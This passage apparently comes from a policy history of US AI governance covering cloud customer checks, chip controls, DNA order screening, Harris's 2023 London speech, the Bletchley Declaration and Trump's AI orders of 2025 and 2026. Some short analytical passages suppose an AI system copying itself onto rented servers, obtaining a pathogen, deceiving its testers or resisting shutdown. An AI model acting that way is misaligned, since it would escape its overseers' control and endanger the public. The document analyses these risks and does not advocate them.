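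The scope of the identity checks also drew criticism. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure counts the main cloud providers. The upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although nearly all are small businesses and most probably don't sell cloud services. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* called the definition of a cloud product "expansive" because it included services that direct internet traffic or deliver web pages. The law firm also pointed to outside audits and government approval of each company's procedures, though Commerce had only asked whether to require these.

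Commerce officials justified the rule partly by quoting the executive order's list of harms, which included fraud, discrimination and bias, but checking a foreign customer's address would do nothing about discrimination.

### The rule's fate and the chip controls of 2026

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction to collect AI reports. The identity checks came from a separate order that Trump had issued in 2021, so Commerce could still have finished them.

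Officials meanwhile became more worried about another group of cloud customers, Chinese companies. In October 2023 Commerce barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China, but the rule did not clearly forbid renting out their computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could apparently rent time on chips they could not buy, and demand rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In May 2025 Commerce warned chip suppliers that a cloud provider training models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

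On 19 November 2026 Commerce went further with an interim rule on "remote access". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to export advanced chips if they know a data center will use the chips to give companies from China, or other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask foreign data centers whether they have such customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

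| | Draft of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency over malicious cyber activity | Export-control law |
| Foreign customers | All | Companies from China and other embargoed countries |
| Main duty | Check identities and report large training runs | Obtain a license |
| AI trigger | 10^26 operations, in the order's interim definition | Access to about 750 chips |

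At 35% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new limit is far stricter for the customers it covers. It also requires permission, while the draft required only a report. But Commerce aimed the limit at data centers abroad, so it does not replace general identity checks by American providers.

Commerce said the rule would hinder the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that export controls did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the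 customer. Commerce had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient.

### How DNA screening works

Biologists routinely order custom DNA and RNA from companies that build the molecules to a sequence the customer sends. The companies can compare each order with databases of "sequences of concern", such as toxin genes or genes from dangerous viruses, and check whether the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to buy it. Officials call these checks "nucleic acid synthesis screening" because DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids.

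A customer who orders the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein should get it without trouble. If an order matches part of a deadly virus, the company selling the DNA can ask which laboratory the customer works for and why the work needs that sequence. It can then refuse the order and alert the authorities.

Biden wrote in Section 4.4(b) that AI could "substantially" increase the risk that people would misuse synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders is a sensible response because a chatbot can give instructions but cannot supply the material. It also works whichever model someone used, including models with published weights and models far below the compute thresholds. But a buyer may evade it by going to a company that does not screen, splitting an order among several companies, or using a benchtop machine that makes DNA. An AI design tool might also propose a sequence that acts like a known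 toxin but is too different to match the database.

### The framework of 2024

The health department issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, and that the government revised its guidance in 2023. Biden then made screening a condition of federal money. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

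The office released the framework on 29 April 2024, two days late. The condition also covered the benchtop machines, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness office. Suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet some basic information-security requirements, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a forum summary.

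This is an ordinary use of federal spending. The government required researchers who took its grants to buy from suppliers that screened orders, and relied on suppliers wanting their business rather than ordering any company to screen. A private laboratory with no federal money could still buy from any supplier. Even so, the condition gave the executive order some of the leverage it lacked elsewhere. The Belfer Center's *Action on AI*, an early assessment, warned that the order's lack of funding and enforcement measures would limit progress.

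Enforcement was the weak point here too, because suppliers attested to their own compliance. The advocacy group ARI said in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that self-attestation had left "dangerous gaps", and called for outside audits and for testers who would try to get dangerous orders past the companies. Biden had anticipated part of this by telling the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests of screening systems and report the results every year.

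### The order of May 2025

Trump removed the framework's original mandate when he revoked Biden's AI order. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace the framework.

Observers disagreed about the effect of Trump's order. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), credited him with speeding up a move toward compulsory screening, partly because the order called for enforcement mechanisms. The 2026 history of screening policy holds that he "countermanded" the funding requirements and left the path forward uncertain. The order's text gives AEI's view some support, since Trump asked for a new framework and not for an end to screening, but later events have favored the more pessimistic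 view.

In a letter published in June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked the science office whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In July the White House released a policy on high-risk biological experiments under the same order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. That policy replaced separate rules on dangerous research. In early September ASPR still said on its page that agencies "will revise or replace" the screening framework.

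Suppliers may have kept screening orders, as many did before 2024. But a company deciding whether to pay for better databases could not know what standard the government would set, or when.

### Two kinds of misuse

The table applies the five tests to both controls.

| Test | Cloud customers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Foreign hackers, possibly with AI's help | People who misuse synthetic DNA, possibly with AI's help |
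| Who is in danger | The United States and its infrastructure | The United States, and in practice anyone a pathogen could reach |
| Legal power | Emergency powers over foreign transactions | Conditions on research grants |
| Binding force | None, because the rule stayed a draft | On grantees' purchases, but under revision since May 2025 |
| Earlier work | Identity checks, from 2021 | Voluntary guidance, from 2010 |

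The cloud provisions fit the idea of a limited extraordinary measure better than anything else in the executive order, because Biden based them on a formally declared emergency. He added AI to an existing emergency about hacking, declared eight years earlier, so he did not have to persuade anyone that AI itself threatened the nation's survival.

The 1977 act also limited what he could say, because a president can use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A foreign hacker fits this description, but a San Francisco company that loses control of its own model does not. Even a president who fully believed the extinction warning would have had trouble using the act against the American laboratories whose leaders had signed the warning.

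DNA screening required no exceptional power, yet it addressed harm closer in scale to what the warnings described. The signatories of the May statement had ranked AI beside pandemics, and a person with AI's help might kill millions by engineering one. But Biden asked officials to identify sequences that posed a risk to "the national security of the United States", and he treated AI as a tool that makes a human attacker more dangerous.

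Both controls might have hindered an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, though neither was designed for that. A model trying to copy itself onto rented servers would have needed an account, and one trying to obtain a pathogen would have faced the same checks as a human buyer. The draft cloud rule would have been the weaker obstacle, because providers would not have had to verify customers who appeared to be American.

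## Vice President Harris's London speech

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the United States embassy in London. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park the same day, and Harris attended it the next day. The journalist Nadia Bilbassy-Charters (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* that Harris spoke for 15 minutes to about 250 guests, including former prime minister Theresa May.

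Shortly before the speech, Harris's office sent reporters a background note from an unnamed White House official. The speech was meant to define AI safety, present a vision of AI that serves the public interest, and offer American policy as a model for other countries. The official wrote that "many voices" wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. Harris agreed that those threats were profound, but she would use her time in Britain to argue for action on harms already happening. The official added that she often asked "existential to whom?" when people spoke to her of existential threats.

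Some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's summit. MacAskill and Coulter (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI*, reported for Reuters that Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, said this "undermines the core focus here". A source in Britain's technology department said an American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, though "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

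There was some rivalry between the British and US governments. Stickings noted in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* that Sunak had announced a British AI safety institute a week before the speech and billed it as a world first. A White House official wanted Harris to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". That evening Sunak, her host, called the speech "incredibly significant".

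### How the meaning of "existential" changed

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) first described what AI might do for medicine, farming and the climate. She then warned of cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of ...". She called the threats profound "without question" and said they demanded "global action".

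Harris's remarks went further than the executive order, which does not contain the word "existential", and further than Biden's speech in June, where he passed on scientists' worries. She also began by reporting what others called the threats, but then explained the name as if it were accurate. The words "of course" were not in the excerpts her office sent out beforehand, so she seems to have added them herself.

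Harris's examples fall short of the threat to human existence she described. A disease that killed eight million people would be among the worst disasters in history, but it would kill only about one person in a thousand. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill far more people, but Harris spoke only of millions, and she did not explain how a cyberattack could end human life.

She went on to "additional threats" that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She described four:

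- A faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- The authorities wrongly imprison a young father because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-enabled disinformation.

After each one she asked, "is that not existential", for him, for her, for the father's family and for democracy.

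In the debate over AI, "existential" had a narrower meaning. Nick Bostrom, whose work the pause letter cited, had used "existential risk" since 2002 for a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. Harris began with this meaning, then described harms that "feel" existential, and then asked whether they *are* existential for the person affected. By her third example, the word meant something close to "ruinous".

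Securitization theory partly supports Harris, because the thing under threat (the "referent object") need not be humanity. A country can lose its democracy while all its citizens survive, so a threat to democracy qualifies as existential. Individuals fit less well, since Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought in 1998 that a single person or a small group could seldom get a wider public to treat their survival as a matter of security. Harris tried to do this by describing single cases, which probably worked better in a speech than a statistic about insurance would have.

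The harms differ in whether anyone can correct them. A court can free the father and award him damages, and a regulator can order an insurer to restore a health plan, although either may come too late for the person concerned. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the harm. This difference is the main reason the signatories asked for special priority, and Harris's questions don't address it. If every grave harm is existential, a government can no longer use the word to decide which harms justify unusual measures.

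Harris concluded that a definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to "humanity as a whole" to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and "our most vulnerable populations". She said, "We must manage all these dangers", and did not ask for any unusual measures. A spectrum of risks is managed continuously, with no point at which normal politics gives way to emergency. Harris repeated the claim about human survival, the securitizing move, but within a minute or two she proposed to treat that threat as one risk among many.

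### A danger from attackers only

Harris gave two examples of AI threats to humanity, a cyberattack and the release of a pathogen. In both, a person carries out the attack and AI makes it easier. She did not mention the other danger raised in the 2023 warnings, that people might lose control of an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs.

Her staff had described the danger in the same way, listing the catastrophic threats in the background note as "cyber-attacks or bioweapons". Officials certainly knew that a model might also evade human control, since the order Biden had signed that Monday includes this danger in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. They may have focused on misuse simply because it is easier to explain to a general audience in one sentence.

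Whether the danger is described as misuse or loss of control affects who appears responsible. If the danger is misuse, it comes from terrorists, criminals and hostile states, and an American laboratory that guards its models well is an ally. If the danger is loss of control, even a careful and well-meaning laboratory could cause the disaster, so a government has to look at what the laboratory is building. Harris did say that some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the safety of communities, and she used the point to argue for regulation beyond the companies' voluntary pledges. But this criticism was about careless business and was not specific to AI, since it would apply equally to a maker of unsafe cars.

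### The AI Safety Institute

Of Harris's four main announcements, the most relevant to the warnings was the United States AI Safety Institute, which she said she and Biden "have established". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department "will establish" the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it did not yet exist. The release did not name a budget.

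The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers environments in which to test emerging risks. Its work would focus "particularly" on the most advanced models. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the fact sheet for the speech, also lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming, and guidance on watermarks, discrimination and privacy among its tasks. The institute's mandate therefore covered Harris's full spectrum of risks from the beginning.

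Officials described the US AI safety institute differently to different audiences. At the embassy, Harris said it would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley Park the same day. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, a Reuters story, reports that she said it would evaluate the known and emerging risks of "frontier" models. Raimondo also promised a formal partnership with the British institute and told the academics and companies present that the government could not do the job alone.

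The next day, NIST (2023) sought members for a consortium that would help develop methods for evaluating AI. In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025.

The pause letter's signatories had wanted regulators, but the institute had no power to demand a model from a company or stop a release. Its guidance was for other agencies that might be "considering rulemaking and enforcement". Still, it provided the government with staff whose job was to find out what the strongest models could do, which neither the companies' pledges nor the reporting duty had done.

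### Rules for the government's own AI

Harris also said that the administration was taking steps to ensure that government AI "advances the public interest". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had published a draft memorandum for this purpose that day. OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) gave the public until 5 December to respond.

The draft is by far the most detailed of the four measures. Under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agencies would have 60 days after the final memorandum to appoint the chief AI officers that Biden had ordered. Any AI that affected people's rights or safety would have to meet minimum standards by 1 August 2024, or the agency would have to stop using it. The agency would have to:

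- assess the system's purpose, risks and data in writing
- test it in real conditions
- have people who had not built it review it
- monitor it afterwards, with a human review at least once a year

If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the system. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would interfere with critical operations, but had to tell OMB within 30 days.

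The draft listed uses of AI that agencies had to presume would affect rights. The list includes facial matching in law enforcement and "public insurance care-allocation systems", which are close to two of Harris's four examples. But the draft covered only AI used by federal agencies or on their behalf. State and local police make most arrests in the United States, and private insurers run many health plans, so the draft might not have helped the imprisoned father or the elderly man. It offered nothing to the woman threatened with deepfakes. The item nearest to disinformation concerns AI that an agency uses to block or hide protected speech, which is almost the opposite worry.

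The draft also excluded AI in national security systems. It did not address extinction and was not meant to. OMB issued the final memorandum on 28 March 2024 after receiving more than 200 submissions, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in 2025.

### Military AI and the foundations' money

Harris announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, though the White House fact sheet lists 31. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives 32, apparently counting the United States. The number had risen to 47 by late November, according to the US military's Joint Base San Antonio.

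Harris described the declaration on military AI in stronger terms than its text supports. She said it included "a rigorous legal review process" and a commitment that AI systems would always operate within international humanitarian law. Steene, a Defense Department official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks quote its text, under which states "should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Legal review is therefore an example of a step a state might take. The declaration is not legally binding and consists of ten measures that states "should" carry out.

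One of the ten measures comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything Harris said in London. Under it, states should be able to respond when a deployed system shows "unintended behavior", for example by disengaging or deactivating it. Steene and Jenks illustrate this with self-destruct systems on rockets, but stopping a rocket is far simpler than stopping an AI system that resists being switched off.

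The declaration's first version, which the State Department published in February 2023, called on states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). The November version omits this clause, and CNAS (2024) urged the United States to seek agreement on the nuclear norms that had been dropped. The clause addressed one of the few ways AI might plausibly contribute to the death of a large part of humanity. The declaration cannot have been a response to the warnings, because it came out five weeks before the pause letter, and the removal of the nuclear clause after the warnings appeared suggests that they had little influence on it.

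In February 2026 the United States and China declined to join a different declaration on military AI, which about a third of the countries at a summit supported, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

Harris's last announcement was funding from ten philanthropies, including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. She said they had made "an initial commitment of $200 million" in response to her call, and the White House's *VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI* called the pledge "unprecedented". But the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said the foundations were "already investing more than $200 million" in these priorities. The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* likewise described money already "invested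 in this field" and work that built on years of funding. Much of the sum was therefore not new, although the foundations did promise to coordinate future grants.

The money was for democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency, and international rules. Some of that could relate to the most powerful models, but most of the projects Open Society described concerned elections, labor rights, discrimination, and monopoly.

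### Present harms or extinction

Harris was joining an argument that had begun that spring. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their critique of language models. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" fed the hype around AI and drew attention away from what companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that the danger came from the people and corporations deploying these systems, and called for regulation to hold them accountable.

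Geoffrey Hinton took nearly the opposite view. In early May, just after he left Google to speak freely about AI, CNN asked him about Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020 in a dispute over that same critique. He said her concerns, and those of others like her, were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Harris's question "existential to whom?" reads almost like an answer to Hinton, although she did not name him.

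The day after the May statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that runaway AI was probably some way off, even in the opinion of most signatories, so society should give more weight to serious harms that were nearer. Dan Hendrycks, who had organized the statement, answered such criticism by saying that societies could manage several risks at once and that bias and misinformation also mattered.

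Part of the disagreement is about evidence. Courts and journalists have documented wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, whereas nobody has observed an AI system causing an extinction. People who put present harms first think it unreasonable to neglect known victims because of a forecast. Their opponents reply that a government that waits for an extinction will act too late, and that even a small probability of human extinction outweighs a great deal of ordinary harm. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't settle how small a probability is still worth acting on.

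Gebru and her colleagues thought concern about catastrophic risks competes with concern about present harms, because a company that warns of its product's godlike power is advertising it, and because legislators have limited time. Hendrycks disagreed. Both may be right about different resources, since officials can write rules on deepfakes and on pathogens in the same month, but a summit has a fixed number of hours and a vice president can give only one speech there.

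The remedies overlap only partly. Independent audits, legal liability and outside access to models would help with both kinds of harm, but other measures address only one. A compute threshold would not protect a man whose insurer uses a small, faulty program, and a very large model could still deceive its testers if biased facial recognition were banned. Someone who believed that all AI safety was one spectrum might fund work on one kind of harm and expect it to reduce the other.

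### Did she widen the agenda or dilute the warning?

On a favorable reading, Harris added to the list of dangers without removing any. She put the threat to humanity first and said it demanded global action. The White House official wrote that governments "can and must address both categories of harm". Sunak's summit was already about the most advanced models, so a speech that covered other dangers filled a gap. She also had reason to think some people had been missing from the discussion. In July she had met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders to hear their concerns about AI, and her staff wrote that she wanted people to ask "Who has been at the table?"

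The objection to this reading is that Harris spent about 55 words on the danger to humanity and about twice as many on the four other harms. Of her four announcements, only the institute was aimed at the most powerful models. The White House circulated the New York Times headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". A reader who saw only that headline would have thought she was worried about harms other than extinction.

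The next day, The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) accused Harris of retreating to civil rights, the subject she knew best, when "this poorly-programmed technology might kill all of us". It predicted that the debate would split into two camps, with Elon Musk and the British political adviser Dominic Cummings on one side, and Harris and Meta's Nick Clegg on the other. It also pointed out that people had lost health cover, voters had been lied to and innocent people had been jailed long before AI.

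Parts of this criticism are unfair. Harris said that the threats could "endanger the very existence of humanity", although the magazine claimed that she had not explicitly acknowledged that AI could kill everyone. The point about old harms is also weaker than it looks. A careless clerk can wrongly cancel a few health plans, but a faulty program can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and the people affected may find nobody who can explain the decision.

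The stronger argument that Harris diluted the warnings rests on what she proposed. She agreed that AI might end humanity, but called for the same standards, laws, cooperation and company responsibility that she wanted for a faulty insurance algorithm. She did not ask for any limit on the development of more powerful models. In her defense, Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government, and Harris mentioned this. But Biden had justified that requirement by national security, not the survival of humanity. Her speech came closer to accepting the threat than any other statement by Biden or Harris that year, but none of the measures in it depended on that threat.

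Harris seems to have broadened the agenda while weakening the word "existential." The administration did not drop any policy on advanced AI because of the speech. But officials who wanted to argue for exceptional measures would have found it harder afterwards, because their vice president had defined the threat to humanity as one part of a spectrum.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On the day of the speech, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement at the summit, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both signed. Unlike Harris, the signatories wrote that substantial risks might arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. They saw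 potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The declaration also covers the harms that Harris feared the summit would neglect. Before turning to advanced models, it lists fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content, and calls all of these issues "critically important". Her complaint about an overriding focus on catastrophe therefore does not fit the summit's main document very well, though the sessions may have been narrower. Negotiators had settled the text, or very nearly, by the time she spoke, so the speech is very unlikely to have influenced it.

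The United States put its name to three different accounts of the danger within three days:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Harris's speech | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity's existence | No | Yes | No, but "catastrophic" harm |
| Loss of control | Yes, as evasion of human oversight | No | Yes |
| Everyday harms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New duty on AI developers | Reports to the government | None | None |

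None of them links the loss of control to a threat to humanity's survival, the danger that most worried people like Hinton. The omission is easiest to understand in the declaration, since 29 parties with very different interests had to agree on every word. For the same reason, an American signature on it is weaker evidence of what Washington believed than a speech its own officials wrote.

The declaration is an almost pure example of risk-based securitization. In it, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but did not require it.

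The summit produced one more text on the day Harris attended, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, ten countries, the European Union and leading companies recognized the importance of working together on testing AI models. The countries included the United States but not China, and the companies included Musk's xAI.

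## The revocation of 2025 and the voluntary testing order of 2026

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Donald Trump said he would cancel it if he won and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise to cancel the order in its platform, which called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas".

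Fortune (2024) reported more specific complaints. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, objected to the computing-power threshold and said Americans would "hamstring" themselves with onerous rules while China pressed ahead. His business partner Ben Horowitz said the two had discussed the party's proposals with Trump at a dinner. JD Vance, Trump's running mate and a former venture capitalist, worried that early regulation would entrench the companies already dominating the industry. Andreessen overstated his complaint, because Biden had set no limit on the size of model that anyone could train.

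Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, objected to the form of the order, saying the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

### Two orders in three days

Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order is the 59th. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration and "climate extremism", and none concerned AI.

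Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and said that AI systems had to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. Trump also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its two memoranda on the government's own AI.

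Fortune (2025) noted that the January order did not identify the policies that were holding AI back. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), is only a little more specific. It accuses Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and wrongly attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January.

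The charge of control fits what the pause letter's signers had asked for better than it fits Biden's order, which required developers only to file reports. Neither of Trump's orders discusses whether the most capable models might be dangerous.

### What lapsed and what survived

| Measure | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Ended, with no final rule in place |
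| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Ended, with no final rule in place |
| DNA screening as a condition of research grants | Mandate gone, replacement still pending in September 2026 |
| Safeguards for the government's own AI | Replaced by Trump's budget office in 2025 |
| Company pledges of 2023 | Unaffected, since they had no legal force |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept, under a new name |
| National emergency over foreign hackers | Kept |

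The revocation withdrew an instruction but not the president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. Congress had granted that power, so Trump's Commerce Department could have sent AI developers another survey at any time.

Biden had used his AI order to amend the emergency over hackers that Obama declared in 2015, so Trump had to clarify the emergency's status. On 17 March 2025 he wrote to the Speaker of the House that the AI order had been revoked but that the emergency "remains in effect". Biden's national security memoranda, including the AI memorandum of October 2024 with its voluntary tests of leading models, also stayed in force after Trump's first day. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of them to cancel.

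### The institute under a new name

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by them. The center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would still sign voluntary testing agreements with developers.

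Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group ARI thought the core mission had continued under a new name, and he attributed this to support from both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). But Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the renaming marked a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

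MacKenzie is right about the center's daily work, and Carvao is right about the list of dangers. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Eight months earlier, Biden's memorandum had asked the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick's statement mentions neither ability. The word "demonstrable" also makes them harder to include, since losing control of AI was then mostly a predicted danger. The center's new tasks included looking for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

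Testing continued and produced the kind of evidence that Harris's institute was meant to provide. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with the center under a partnership announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The best answered about 67% correctly, and even models that recognized a question as potentially harmful usually answered it.

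### What led to the order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, sixteen months after the revocation. He named no event as its cause. In the order, he praised himself for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, then conceded that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations".

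Almost every instruction that follows is about hacking. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian computer systems. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order was therefore probably more a reaction to what new models could do to software than a late answer to the letters of 2023.

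Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the final text "a scaled-back version" of that draft. The law firm Pillsbury also mentions reports that the order was edited to satisfy industry. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, writes that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be true if the leaked text already contained the changes, but if it was the draft Trump had rejected, very little was scaled back.

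### How the voluntary tests work

The order defines a new category, the "covered frontier model", entirely by skill at hacking. Three agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides what test result puts a model in the category. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

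Under the framework that the agencies had to design, a developer can:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early.

The partners are included because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A bank or an electricity company that can use a new model to search its own software may repair the flaws before criminals get hold of the model.

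Cameron (2026), in the Scientific American report *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described the 30 days as a chance to assess models before release, but the order's wording is looser. The period ends when the company releases the model to partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public one. If a company skips the partners, the order gives no date from which to count the 30 days. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that offered one afternoon would comply.

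Nothing in this section of Trump's order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But that limit applies only to this section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so officials could still act under another law.

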